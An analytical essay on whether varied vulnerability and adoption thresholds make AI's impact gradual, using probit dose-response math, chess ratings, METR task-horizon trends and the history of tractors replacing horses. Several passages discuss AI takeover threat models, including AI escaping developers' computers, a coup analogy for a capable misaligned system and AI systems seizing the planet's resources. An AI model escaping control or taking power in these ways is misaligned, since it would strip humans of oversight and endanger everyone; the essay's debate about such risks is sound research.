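# How differences among targets and adopters smooth the effects of AI capability thresholds

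## The argument that varied thresholds make AI's effects gradual

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have mostly improved in small steps, but people who study their risks disagree about whether the consequences will be sudden or gradual. Some expect sudden change. They argue that the practical effects depend on whether a system can do a particular task, such as breaking into a hospital's network or taking over a firm's accounts, and that a system improving a little every month can go from failing at that task to succeeding in a short time. Others answer that the world's many hospitals and firms differ in their defences, budgets and habits, so they will become vulnerable to AI, or adopt it, at different levels of performance. On this view, the total effect should build gradually even if each single change is abrupt. Sceptics of sudden catastrophe add that gradual change gives the world time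 to react.

### How steady progress could bring sudden danger

An AI system whose general intelligence rises at a constant rate may still go quickly from outwitting people occasionally to doing so nearly always. People who argue this point to chess engines, the replacement of horses and the recent rise of coding agents. They have the same worry about a set of abilities that would be dangerous in combination: escaping from a developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. All of these depend on general intelligence, and none seems to need performance far above that of the best humans, so they could arrive close together. If one lagged, people would have time to study the others in isolation, but the others would also be more advanced by the time it arrived.

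Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use nuclear fission to illustrate the same idea. The example appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement. As someone adds uranium to a pile, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly from just under one to just over one, and the reaction goes from dying out to continuing to grow. They see something similar in evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, have much the same gross anatomy and evolved in small steps, yet only humans have travelled to the moon.

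The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book, thought it skipped the period that matters most. "Sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself to superintelligence almost at once). He allowed that the step from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence might take only months or years, which is still far slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky had once entertained. MacAskill argued that in that time people would learn what the first superintelligent systems were going to be like, and could put vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Humans would align a system just short of human level, then work with it to align the next, more capable one, and so on.

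Rob Bensinger, who defends the book's position, answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smooth growth in cognitive ability does not always produce smooth growth in practical power or real-world impact. This is a real gap, because MacAskill's passage is about how intelligence grows, and that alone does not show how quickly attackers overwhelm hospitals or firms shed staff. The argument needs a link between ability and impact, and differences among targets and adopters are the natural candidate.

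### A river and a village

A village beside a rising river illustrates the parts of the argument. The water level represents capability, or how well an AI system performs at some kind of task, treated as a quantity that rises over time. Each house is a target, meaning an organisation, system or defence that an AI-enabled attack or failure could harm. The height of its doorstep is its threshold, the level of capability at which the target can no longer withstand the attack or failure. The village also has mills, whose wheels turn only when the water is deep enough. The millers are adopters, the people or organisations that decide whether to use the technology. The depth a mill needs is its miller's threshold, the level of capability at which the system becomes worth using.

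The aggregate effect is the total damage to all the houses, with the clinic counting for more than the garden shed. For the millers, it would be the total amount of flour. A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows people the danger in time to act. The first flooded cellar is a warning shot if the villagers learn from it while they can still move.

Each household floods abruptly, but the village as a whole floods gradually if its doorsteps stand at many different heights. Smoothing means that many sharp steps add up to a gradual total, and the spread of the thresholds is how widely they differ.

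### The premises

In full, the sceptical argument has five premises:

1. Thresholds differ widely from one target or adopter to the next.
2. Crossing one threshold does not bring down the others.
3. No common cause ties the thresholds together.
4. No single target carries most of the possible harm.
5. Capability rises slowly compared with the spread of the thresholds.

The argument's two conclusions are that AI's aggregate effect rises gradually and that people get usable warning before the worst effects.

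The opening premise, that targets differ in how hard they are to breach, is the least controversial. A bank with a large security team and a clinic with an old, unpatched server will not fall to the same attacker on the same day. But these differences don't make the effects gradual if one breach leads to others. Water in one house does not raise the river for its neighbors, but a breached software supplier can give an attacker access to many of its customers. A nuclear pile is the extreme case, because each fission sets off others.

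A common cause is a separate problem for the argument. If all the houses stand behind one embankment, they flood together when it bursts, even if their doorsteps differ in height by metres and no house affects its neighbours. Similarly, many organisations rely on the same program, supplier or AI model, and a flaw in it exposes them all, however different they look from outside.

An example from Bensinger, who uses it for another purpose, illustrates the problem of concentrated harm. Someone says that his general can never stage a coup, because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but a coup has one target, the government, and once the army is large enough the general can take it. The country has no other governments with higher and lower thresholds to average over. If most of the possible harm from AI lies in one such event, gradual growth in the smaller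 harms is little evidence of when the large one will come.

The last premise concerns time. If the lowest doorstep in a village is one metre above the river and the highest is five, water rising ten centimetres a day takes forty days to get from the first house to the last. Water rising four metres an hour takes one hour. Likewise, the length of an AI transition depends on both how widely the thresholds vary and how fast capability rises, so showing only that targets vary does not establish that the transition will be long.

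Where a premise fails, the argument from varied thresholds gives no reason to expect AI's effects to be gradual. They might still be gradual for another reason, for instance because the organisations involved are slow to act.

### From gradual effects to usable warning

The second conclusion also requires a sixth premise, that people notice the early harms, understand them, and act on them before capability reaches the thresholds where the serious harm lies. Water in the lowest cellar helps the village only if someone sees it, realises that it came from the river and not a burst pipe, and persuades the neighbours to leave.

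Each part of that can fail on its own. A theft gives no warning if the victim never discovers it. People learn the wrong lesson if they blame a break-in on a careless employee when the real cause was an AI system that will soon manage the same thing against careful employees. A correct diagnosis may still lead to a poor remedy, and Bensinger expects developers to find an easy local patch for each mishap and press on until the next one surprises them. A good remedy may also come too late. If organisations need two years to replace a vulnerable system, and attackers go from breaching the weakest targets to breaching well-defended ones in one year, even a clear warning is of limited use.

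This premise is easy to overlook. Clara Collier, another reviewer quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, wrote that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, it follows that humanity will have "more than one shot at the goal". She infers a second chance directly from continuous progress, but the inference also depends on whether effects follow capability smoothly and whether anyone learns from the early ones.

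MacAskill is more explicit about the learning. He borrows a distinction from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. MacAskill and Bensinger disagree mainly about how well such lessons apply to the critical try. Bensinger calls early work insufficient rather than irrelevant. He argues that tests on a general who is too weak for a coup do not reliably show how he will behave when he could succeed, and that a treatment that stops him thinking about coups while he is weak has to keep working once he is strong. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, also doubts, for his own reasons, that small failures would give much warning of a large one.

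This disagreement remains however slowly AI capabilities improve. Someone can accept every premise about thresholds and still reject the claim about warning.

### Gradual capability, gradual effects and slow effects

People disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that AI capability rises gradually, that its effects rise gradually, and that its effects rise slowly.

Gradual improvement in AI capability can have either gradual or sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows this formally with an economic model in which firms choose a mix of human and machine workers and AI capability follows a continuous path. Under certain conditions on the scale of firms, the outcome depends on the curvature of one function along that path. If the function is strictly concave, output, human employment and the human share of each firm all change continuously. If it is strictly convex,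 firms are either all human or all machine, and replacement can be sudden because the industry drops the all-human firms once machine production becomes cheaper. An economy might also pass through both phases, with unemployment rising gradually and then spiking, so gradual early effects may not predict later ones.

The reverse combination, in which AI methods improve suddenly but their effects are gradual, is also possible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position close to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay accepts that methods may improve suddenly, but argues that improvements reach the economy only after somebody builds products from them and organisations change how they work, which takes different amounts of time in different sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if progress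 in methods were arbitrarily fast. It therefore does not depend on MacAskill's premise about intelligence, and a jump in the capabilities of a laboratory's latest model would not refute it.

They also make the third claim, that the effects will be slow, on the scale of decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) state in a section heading that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities does.

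But a gradual process can be very fast. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. These figures describe what AI can do, and employers would take additional time to adopt it. Even so, three years is less than many large organisations need to replace their main software.

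MacAskill expects AI progress to be gradual but fast. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, he says he expects massive acceleration and regards it as the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at present rates, in one year. He puts the probability of a much larger explosion at 10–20%. He also doesn't think gradual progress makes AI safe. He describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1–40% as a range, and elsewhere he has put it at 1–10%.

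Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that even a slow transition would probably end in disaster. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page titled *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?* says this "would very likely be catastrophic". They predict an endpoint, not the path to it. They expect power to keep passing to AI systems until some collection of them could take the planet's resources, and the outcome would then depend on what those systems cared about. They treat thresholds mainly as a reason to act early because, they write, nobody knows where the critical ones lie, and there may be little time left once the change is obvious.

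## How a spread of thresholds turns steps into a curve

The village beside the river floods gradually because its doorsteps are at different heights. A short calculation makes this precise and shows how long the flood lasts.

### Adding up the steps

Give each target a number i, a threshold θᵢ and a weight wᵢ. The weight stands for the target's importance, such as the harm that follows if it gives way. (For an adopter, it would be the value of the use.) At capability c, every target with a threshold at or below c has given way, so the aggregate effect is the sum of those targets' weights:

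A(c) = Σ wᵢ, over every i with θᵢ ≤ c

The threshold distribution F(c) is the share of targets whose thresholds lie at or below capability level c. Its graph is a staircase. Each step is 20% of the total with five equal targets but only 0.1% with a thousand, which makes the staircase hard to tell from a smooth curve.

If N equal targets have independent thresholds, the typical gap between the staircase and the curve is √(F(1 − F)/N), where F is the expected share of targets whose thresholds have been crossed. The gap is largest when that share is half, at 5 percentage points for 100 targets and half a point for 10,000. A large step returns if many targets share a flaw or if one target carries much of the weight.

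However, large numbers only bring the total closer to F and don't make F itself gradual. If every doorstep in the village stood at the same height, F would rise in a single step, no matter how many houses there were.

### Poisons and tolerances

One of the oldest uses of this idea is in toxicology. Each animal has a tolerance, the smallest dose that kills it. Because tolerances vary, deaths in a group of animals rise smoothly as the dose increases.

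The American biologist Chester Bliss set out a method for estimating such curves in the 1930s. In 1935 he analysed data on 481 flour beetles, each exposed for five hours to one of eight concentrations of carbon disulphide gas. At 49 milligrams per litre, 6 of 59 beetles died. The deaths rose to 28 of 56 at 61 milligrams, 53 of 59 at 69, and all 60 at 77. Bliss assumed that tolerances follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) when doses are on a logarithmic scale. He converted the percentages into units he called probits, which turn the S-shaped curve into a straight line. A steeper line means that the animals' tolerances vary less. The British statistician David Finney helped make the method standard with his 1947 textbook, *Probit Analysis*.

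These beetles were very alike in their tolerance for the gas. Raising the concentration by 40%, or about half a doubling, took the death rate from 10% to 90%. Suppose that AI capability doubled every six months and that the world's organisations were as alike in their defences as the beetles were in their tolerance. The share that had fallen to attackers would rise along a smooth curve from 10% to 90% in about three months.

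Differences in exposure can also spread events out, even when thresholds are identical. *Collective Decision Dynamics in the Presence of External Drivers* (Bassett, Alderson and Carlson, 2012) simulates 100 people deciding whether to evacuate before a natural disaster. Each person's belief in the danger rises from 0 towards 1 as warnings arrive, and the person leaves once it reaches a threshold. In one version, people also tell each other what they believe. When everyone has a threshold of 0.5, nobody leaves for some time and then everybody leaves within a few steps. When thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, departures rise smoothly.

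The sceptical argument relies on this smoothing. But when the simulated people heard only the official broadcast, varying their thresholds made little difference, probably because each person received the broadcast at a different rate, so people with identical thresholds still left at different times. Sharing beliefs had removed this variation by pulling everyone's opinion towards the average.

Something similar could happen with AI. Two clinics with the same unpatched server may be breached years apart if criminals try only one of them at first. The formula for A(c) leaves this out because it applies the same level of capability to every target at once. If attackers reach targets at different times, the real curve could be more gradual than the thresholds alone imply.

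### From spread to time

To turn the curve into a length of time, suppose that thresholds follow a normal distribution with spread σ, and that capability rises at a constant rate r. In a normal distribution, 10% of the values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and 10% lie more than 1.28 above it. Capability has to cover the distance between those two points, so the transition time T is:

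T ≈ 2.56 × σ ÷ r

One way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, counted in doublings. If the spread of thresholds is two doublings, a target one standard deviation tougher than average requires a system that can handle tasks four times as long as those needed for an average target. Moving from the 10% point to the 90% point then takes slightly more than five doublings, or a 35-fold increase in task length. That transition lasts about 31 months if capability doubles every six months, and about 15 months if it doubles every three. Both the spread and the doubling times are illustrative, and the spread in particular is a guess.

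The targets in both cases are the same clinics and firms with the same defences, yet 38% of them give way in the busiest year of the slower transition, compared with 68% in the busiest year of the faster one. How gradual a transition is therefore depends on the spread of the thresholds divided by the rate of growth. An organisation that needs two years to replace a vulnerable system could finish within the slower transition, but not within the faster one.

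The figure of 2.56 is for a normal distribution, but other simple shapes give similar values. It is 2.77 for thresholds spaced evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and 2.42 for the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails.

A population in two clumps is a more serious exception. Suppose half of all organisations have almost no defences and the other half have professional security teams, with little in between. Total damage then rises in two jumps with a quiet period between them. The transition time is long, as the large spread would suggest, but each jump is abrupt. People could also mistake the quiet period for a sign that the danger had peaked.

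The formula also assumes that the thresholds stay fixed. If every defence improved at a steady rate d, capability would gain on the defences at the rate r − d, which would replace r in the formula. In the illustration, capability grows by two doublings a year. If defences improved by half a doubling a year, the transition would take 41 months instead of 31.

### How fast capability is rising

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, measures growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. It gives human experts and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes human experts, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.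 The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that growth may have sped up since 2024, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found the abilities relevant to AI research to be improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Here is what the formula gives at the seven-month pace and at twice that pace, for three illustrative spreads:

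| Spread of thresholds | Transition time, doubling every 7 months | Transition time, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2 doublings | 36 months | 18 months |
| 4 doublings | 72 months | 36 months |

A population of targets would have to be twice as varied to make up for the faster pace.

It is hard to choose the right row. One hint that the spread is wide for adopters is that METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, because AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings. If the 10% and 90% points for adoption were that far apart, the transition would take nearly six years if time horizons doubled every seven months, and about three years at twice that pace. We can infer little from this about targets of attack,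 because many of them face the same kind of attack, such as a break-in through a known software flaw, and may differ much less.

The growth rate of AI capability is easier to estimate than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, an error of that size would shift the start of the transition by about eight months without changing its length.

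The rate may still be wrong. The true doubling time could be different if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether they were. METR (2026) noted in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It also noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest.

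The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's. A constant gap would delay the start of the transition without changing its length. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about three years at the seven-month pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Slower growth in real work would make the transition longer, though four months of data from one company are limited evidence of a slower trend.

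### When the rate itself changes

The rate may also rise during the transition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

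Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

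The index has its own scale, so these figures do not convert directly into doublings of task length. Still, if the spread of thresholds stays the same on whichever capability scale is used, the transition shortens in proportion to the speed-up. The 31-month transition in the illustration would take 16 months at a speed-up of 1.9, and between 10 and 24 months across the range that METR considered plausible. Outsiders cannot narrow that range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

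METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the process could compound, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. But she also points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace.

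Even mild compounding shortens the transition and makes its second half faster than its first. If the pace again starts at one doubling every six months and the spread is two doublings, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the transition takes 25 months instead of 31. Going from 10% of targets to 50% takes 14 months, and going from 50% to 90% takes 11. People who used the early part to project the rest would overestimate how much time they had left.

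Capability also reaches the public in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that including Anthropic's internal models rules out that reading and shows a real acceleration. The size of a jump matters only relative to the spread of thresholds. If the spread is two doublings, a release one doubling ahead of its predecessor crosses at most 20% of the thresholds at once, and a release four doublings ahead crosses at most 68%.

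### One chess player and all chess players

Chess is a favourite example of steady progress that ends in sudden defeat, and its rating system makes the calculation easy. A player's Elo rating predicts results against other players. If D is an engine's rating minus its opponent's, the engine's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess engine's expected score against an opponent rises from 10% when it is rated 382 Elo points below that opponent to 90% when it is rated 382 points above. The Anthropic researcher Andy Jones has pointed out that engines improved by about 50 points a year for 40 years. At that pace, an engine takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% against the same opponent.

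Jones describes a faster reversal. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. This doesn't quite fit a gain of 50 points a year, which would add 500 points in ten years and raise an engine's expected score from 19% to 81%. Either engines gained about 76 points a year in that decade or the percentages are rough. In either case, one grandmaster's fall from usually winning to usually losing took ten to fifteen years.

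Computers took longer to overtake chess players as a whole than to overtake any single player. An engine that gains 50 rating points a year needs 32 years to rise from 1,200, the level of a modest amateur, to 2,800, the level of a world champion. Computers were beating amateurs long before they could challenge grandmasters.

The comparison between 15 and 32 years overstates the smoothing, however, because the 32 years run from the weakest player in the range to the strongest, and most players are somewhere in the middle. If ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 points (an illustrative figure), an engine would go from outranking 10% of players to outranking 90% in about 15 years, the same time it needs to overwhelm a single opponent.

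### Steep slopes instead of steps

The change takes so long against a single opponent because a threshold is often a steep slope rather than a step. The grandmaster's chance of losing to the engine rises over years. The engine's average score against a randomly chosen player reflects both this slope and the differences between players, and in the chess illustration it would take about 22 years to go from 10% to 90%.

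If the spread between targets and the slope for each one both have the shape of a normal curve, with widths σ and s, their combined width is √(σ² + s²). Narrow slopes therefore add very little. For example, targets with a spread of two doublings and slopes one doubling wide would take 34 months at the six-month pace, compared with 31 for perfectly sharp thresholds.

METR's data show a similar mixture. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Such a curve could arise because success on every task of a given length is partly a matter of chance, or because the model can do some of those tasks and not others. Bliss could not separate these explanations for his beetles because he could not retest a beetle that had died, but METR can run the same model on the same task repeatedly.

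GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It attempted each task only a handful of times, and a task with a true success rate of 90% would still produce six successes out of six about half the time. The slopes from failure to success are therefore somewhat wider than these thirds suggest.

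How much the slope matters depends on how often the user needs the system to succeed. An attacker with a 10% chance of success at each independent attempt has about a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts, so the attacker can breach a target even though the system fails most of the time. Repetition doesn't help on tasks the model always fails. A hospital that wants to use AI to check prescriptions, by contrast, may need the system to be right 99 times out of 100. METR does not report horizons at that reliability because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

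## What the adoption of past technologies shows

The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when few non-users are left. Griliches (1960) found this shape almost everywhere in the spread of hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s, and similar shapes for farm machines and new drugs. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final use.

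Thresholds that follow a bell curve would produce an S-shaped adoption curve if capability rose steadily. But other processes produce the same shape, including some in which the adopters do not differ at all. The S-curves of past technologies are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be that differences among adopters smooth the effects of an invention, and that they will do the same for AI.

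### Calculation or imitation

The economic historian Paul David introduced the threshold account in 1966, in a study of how mechanical reapers spread across the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost about as much on a small farm as on a large one, but it saved more labour on the large one. A machine that costs K dollars a year to own and saves s dollars of labour per acre pays for itself on any farm of more than K/s acres. If it costs $200 a year and saves $2 an acre, the break-even size is 100 acres.

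If the machine improves or wages rise, the machine saves more per acre and the break-even farm size, K/s, falls. At savings of $4 an acre, the break-even size is 50 acres. A farm reaches its threshold when the break-even size falls to its own acreage. If G(x) is the share of farms smaller than x acres, the share that has adopted the machine is 1 − G(K/s).

Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, describes Alan Olmstead's 1975 objection that farmers often owned reapers jointly or hired someone who had one, so a small farm did not have to wait until buying its own machine would pay off. Farm size could also be a result of adoption as well as a cause of it. A 1930 survey found that nearly a third of the farms visited had started working more land because the tractor let them. A threshold is hard to measure after the fact if adoption changes the factor that determined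 it.

Imitation is the rival explanation. In a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, people adopt a product when they hear about it, either from outside sources such as advertising or from people who already have it. If p is the share who have adopted, it grows at the rate

dp/dt = (γ + λp)(1 − p)

where γ is the strength of the outside sources and λ the strength of contact with existing users. With γ at 0.0025 and λ at 0.75 per year, 10% of people adopt within 4.7 years and 90% within 10.5. The result is an S-curve, yet everyone in the model is identical. The start is slow because there are few users to copy, and thresholds play no part.

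The two accounts have different implications for AI. If imitation sets the pace of adoption, anything that helps people learn from one another faster will shorten the transition, however varied they are.

### From horses to tractors

Economists have argued for decades about why American farmers took so long to replace horses with tractors. These are the numbers on farms, leaving out steam tractors:

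| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24.2 million |
| 1920 | 246,000 | 25.7 million |
| 1930 | 920,000 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 1.6 million | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 3.6 million | 7.8 million |
| 1954 | 4.7 million | 4.1 million |

The 1954 census found more tractors than horses and mules, which Southeast AgNet (2026) presents as a milestone in a gradual change. If we take 4.7 million as the final number of tractors, the number on farms rose from 10% to 90% of that total between about 1923 and 1952, a transition time of 29 years.

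The delay is puzzling because a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s, adjusted for inflation, as it did in the 1940s and 1950s. Farmers who bought one in the 1940s could apparently have done so twenty years earlier. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929 a tractor would have been profitable on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, but only about half of those farms had one. She blamed a shortage of credit. Gross doubts this in an earlier version of his paper (2016), because about 80% of Midwestern farms had cars at the time and only 25% had tractors.

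Manuelli and Seshadri could explain the slow spread of tractors without any such obstacle. They modelled a single representative farm that can rent tractors, horses and land freely and picks the most profitable mix each year. Then they fed in the actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960. The changes that mattered most were in tractor quality and wages. Tractor quality, measured by an index they built from technical features, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the real price rose only modestly. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved in the early 1930s and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses takes more labour than working with tractors, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use relative to tractors.

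The model closely matches the actual S-curve of tractor adoption. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and if quality stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so its fit in the years between is the real test.

The model uses a single farm to represent all farms, so it includes no differences among adopters. Adoption is still gradual, because tractor quality and wages changed slowly and because a farm could use tractors for some of its work and horses for the rest. The S-curve alone is therefore no evidence that real farms differed, although the model's good fit doesn't prove that they were alike.

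Early tractors were more useful for some crops than for others. Gross writes that the first commercially successful tractor, Ford's Fordson of 1917, suited wheat but sat too low to drive over growing corn or cotton. According to a 1922 study, tractors of its type could do 77% of the field operations in raising common grains but only 38% of those in raising row crops. A corn farm still needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm, so buying a tractor would have saved the farm almost nothing.

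That changed in 1925, when International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could work in both kinds of field. Competitors copied it. The older type made up 96% of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85% from 1933 to 1940.

Adoption followed the same order. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors grew by an extra 0.4 percentage points for every additional percent of a county's farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. In the 1940s tractors spread through the counties that grew little of either crop and mostly raised hay.

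This looks like real smoothing, since groups of farms with different needs adopted the tractor at different times over three decades. But the corn farms needed an ability that the early tractor lacked, not just a cheaper or stronger version of the same machine. Gross argues that the early tractor could not have replaced their horses at any price. The corn farms got that ability when International Harvester finished a single project. The company's executives had voted to stop funding it in 1921, and only special funding from the company's president kept it alive.

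The gap in tractor adoption between wheat and corn regions therefore depended on both the farms and the order in which engineers solved problems. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn regions as in wheat regions, adoption across the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930. An AI system that gained many abilities in a single release would leave less room for this kind of staggered adoption.

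### Jones's horses

Jones, in *Horses*, draws a very different lesson from the same history, that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, with no effect on horses for the first 120. Then, Jones writes, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The 90% figure is too high for 1930 to 1950, when the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 59%. The number fell by almost 90% only over the longer period from 1920 to 1960. Farm counts leave out horses in towns, but the essay *Learning more from horse employment history* reports a similar decline in the whole US horse population, to 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960.

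The decline in the number of horses and mules on farms accelerated sharply in percentage terms, but the number of animals lost each year was nearly steady. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the total fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, by 46% from 1940 to 1950 and by 57% from 1950 to 1958. The average decline was about 560,000 animals a year in the first period, 670,000 in the second and 550,000 in the third. The largest loss in any year after 1940 was 979,000, in 1946, or less than 4% of the 1920 total.

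Jones's reading holds on the time scale he uses. A forty-year fall looks sudden on a chart that starts with the first steam engines in 1700, but it lasted the whole career of a farmer who started work in 1920.

The number of horses also lagged behind farmers' decisions. Between 1920 and 1930 it fell by 26%, but the number of colts under a year old fell by 64%, from 1.6 million to 574,000. Farmers stopped replacing their horses long before the horses were gone. Horses can live for more than twenty years, so part of the gradual decline came from their lifespan and would have happened even if every farmer had stopped breeding them on the same day.

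A single farm could switch from animals to tractors abruptly for one job and slowly for the rest. In 1940, 19% of farms had both tractors and horses or mules, and only 5% had tractors alone, so about four out of five farms with a tractor still kept animals. USDA's *Horses and Mules* shows that the share of farms with any horses or mules fell from 80% in 1930 to 54% in 1950 and 31% in 1959. Many of the remaining animals did little work. In 1956, according to Csorba, farmers still used horses on about 12% of the land they planted with corn and cotton planters, but on only about 2.5% of the land they worked with disk harrows. Two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals at all did so on fewer than ten days that year.

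Jones's other example involves one task at one company, which has few of the differences that stretched the tractor's adoption over decades. He and other early employees of Anthropic used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. Six months after Claude became good enough to answer some of them, 80% of the questions that people used to ask him had disappeared. The national transition could still be slow, but that would not have made the change any less sudden for him.

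### What the shape of a curve can rule out

Even if many processes produce an S-shaped adoption curve, the curve's details might still distinguish them. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2007), the economist Peyton Young works out what pattern of acceleration each process allows when people differ in almost any way.

The simplest process is delay, in which everybody would benefit from the technology but some people take longer to adopt it. Suppose that half of a population has a 50% chance of adopting each year and the other half a 10% chance. Then 30% of the population adopts in the first year, 17% in the second and 10% in the third. The curve of total adoption is steepest at the start and then flattens, because the quick people leave the pool of non-adopters first. Young proves that no mixture of rates can produce the familiar S-shaped curve, so something else has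 to make adoption speed up.

In Bass's model, people adopt a technology partly through contact with its users. Young lets people differ in how readily they respond to advertising and to one another, and finds that the rate of new adoption divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population that has adopted, must still fall continuously. Adoption therefore cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted.

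Social influence and learning are less restrictive. Under social influence, people adopt once enough others have, as in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model. Under learning, they wait until they have seen enough good results from earlier users. In both cases, adoption can keep accelerating past the halfway point and can for a time grow faster than exponentially. In Young's model, a distinctive sign of learning is that adoption slows down at the very start, because the few optimists who try the technology first soon run out and their results take time to persuade anyone else.

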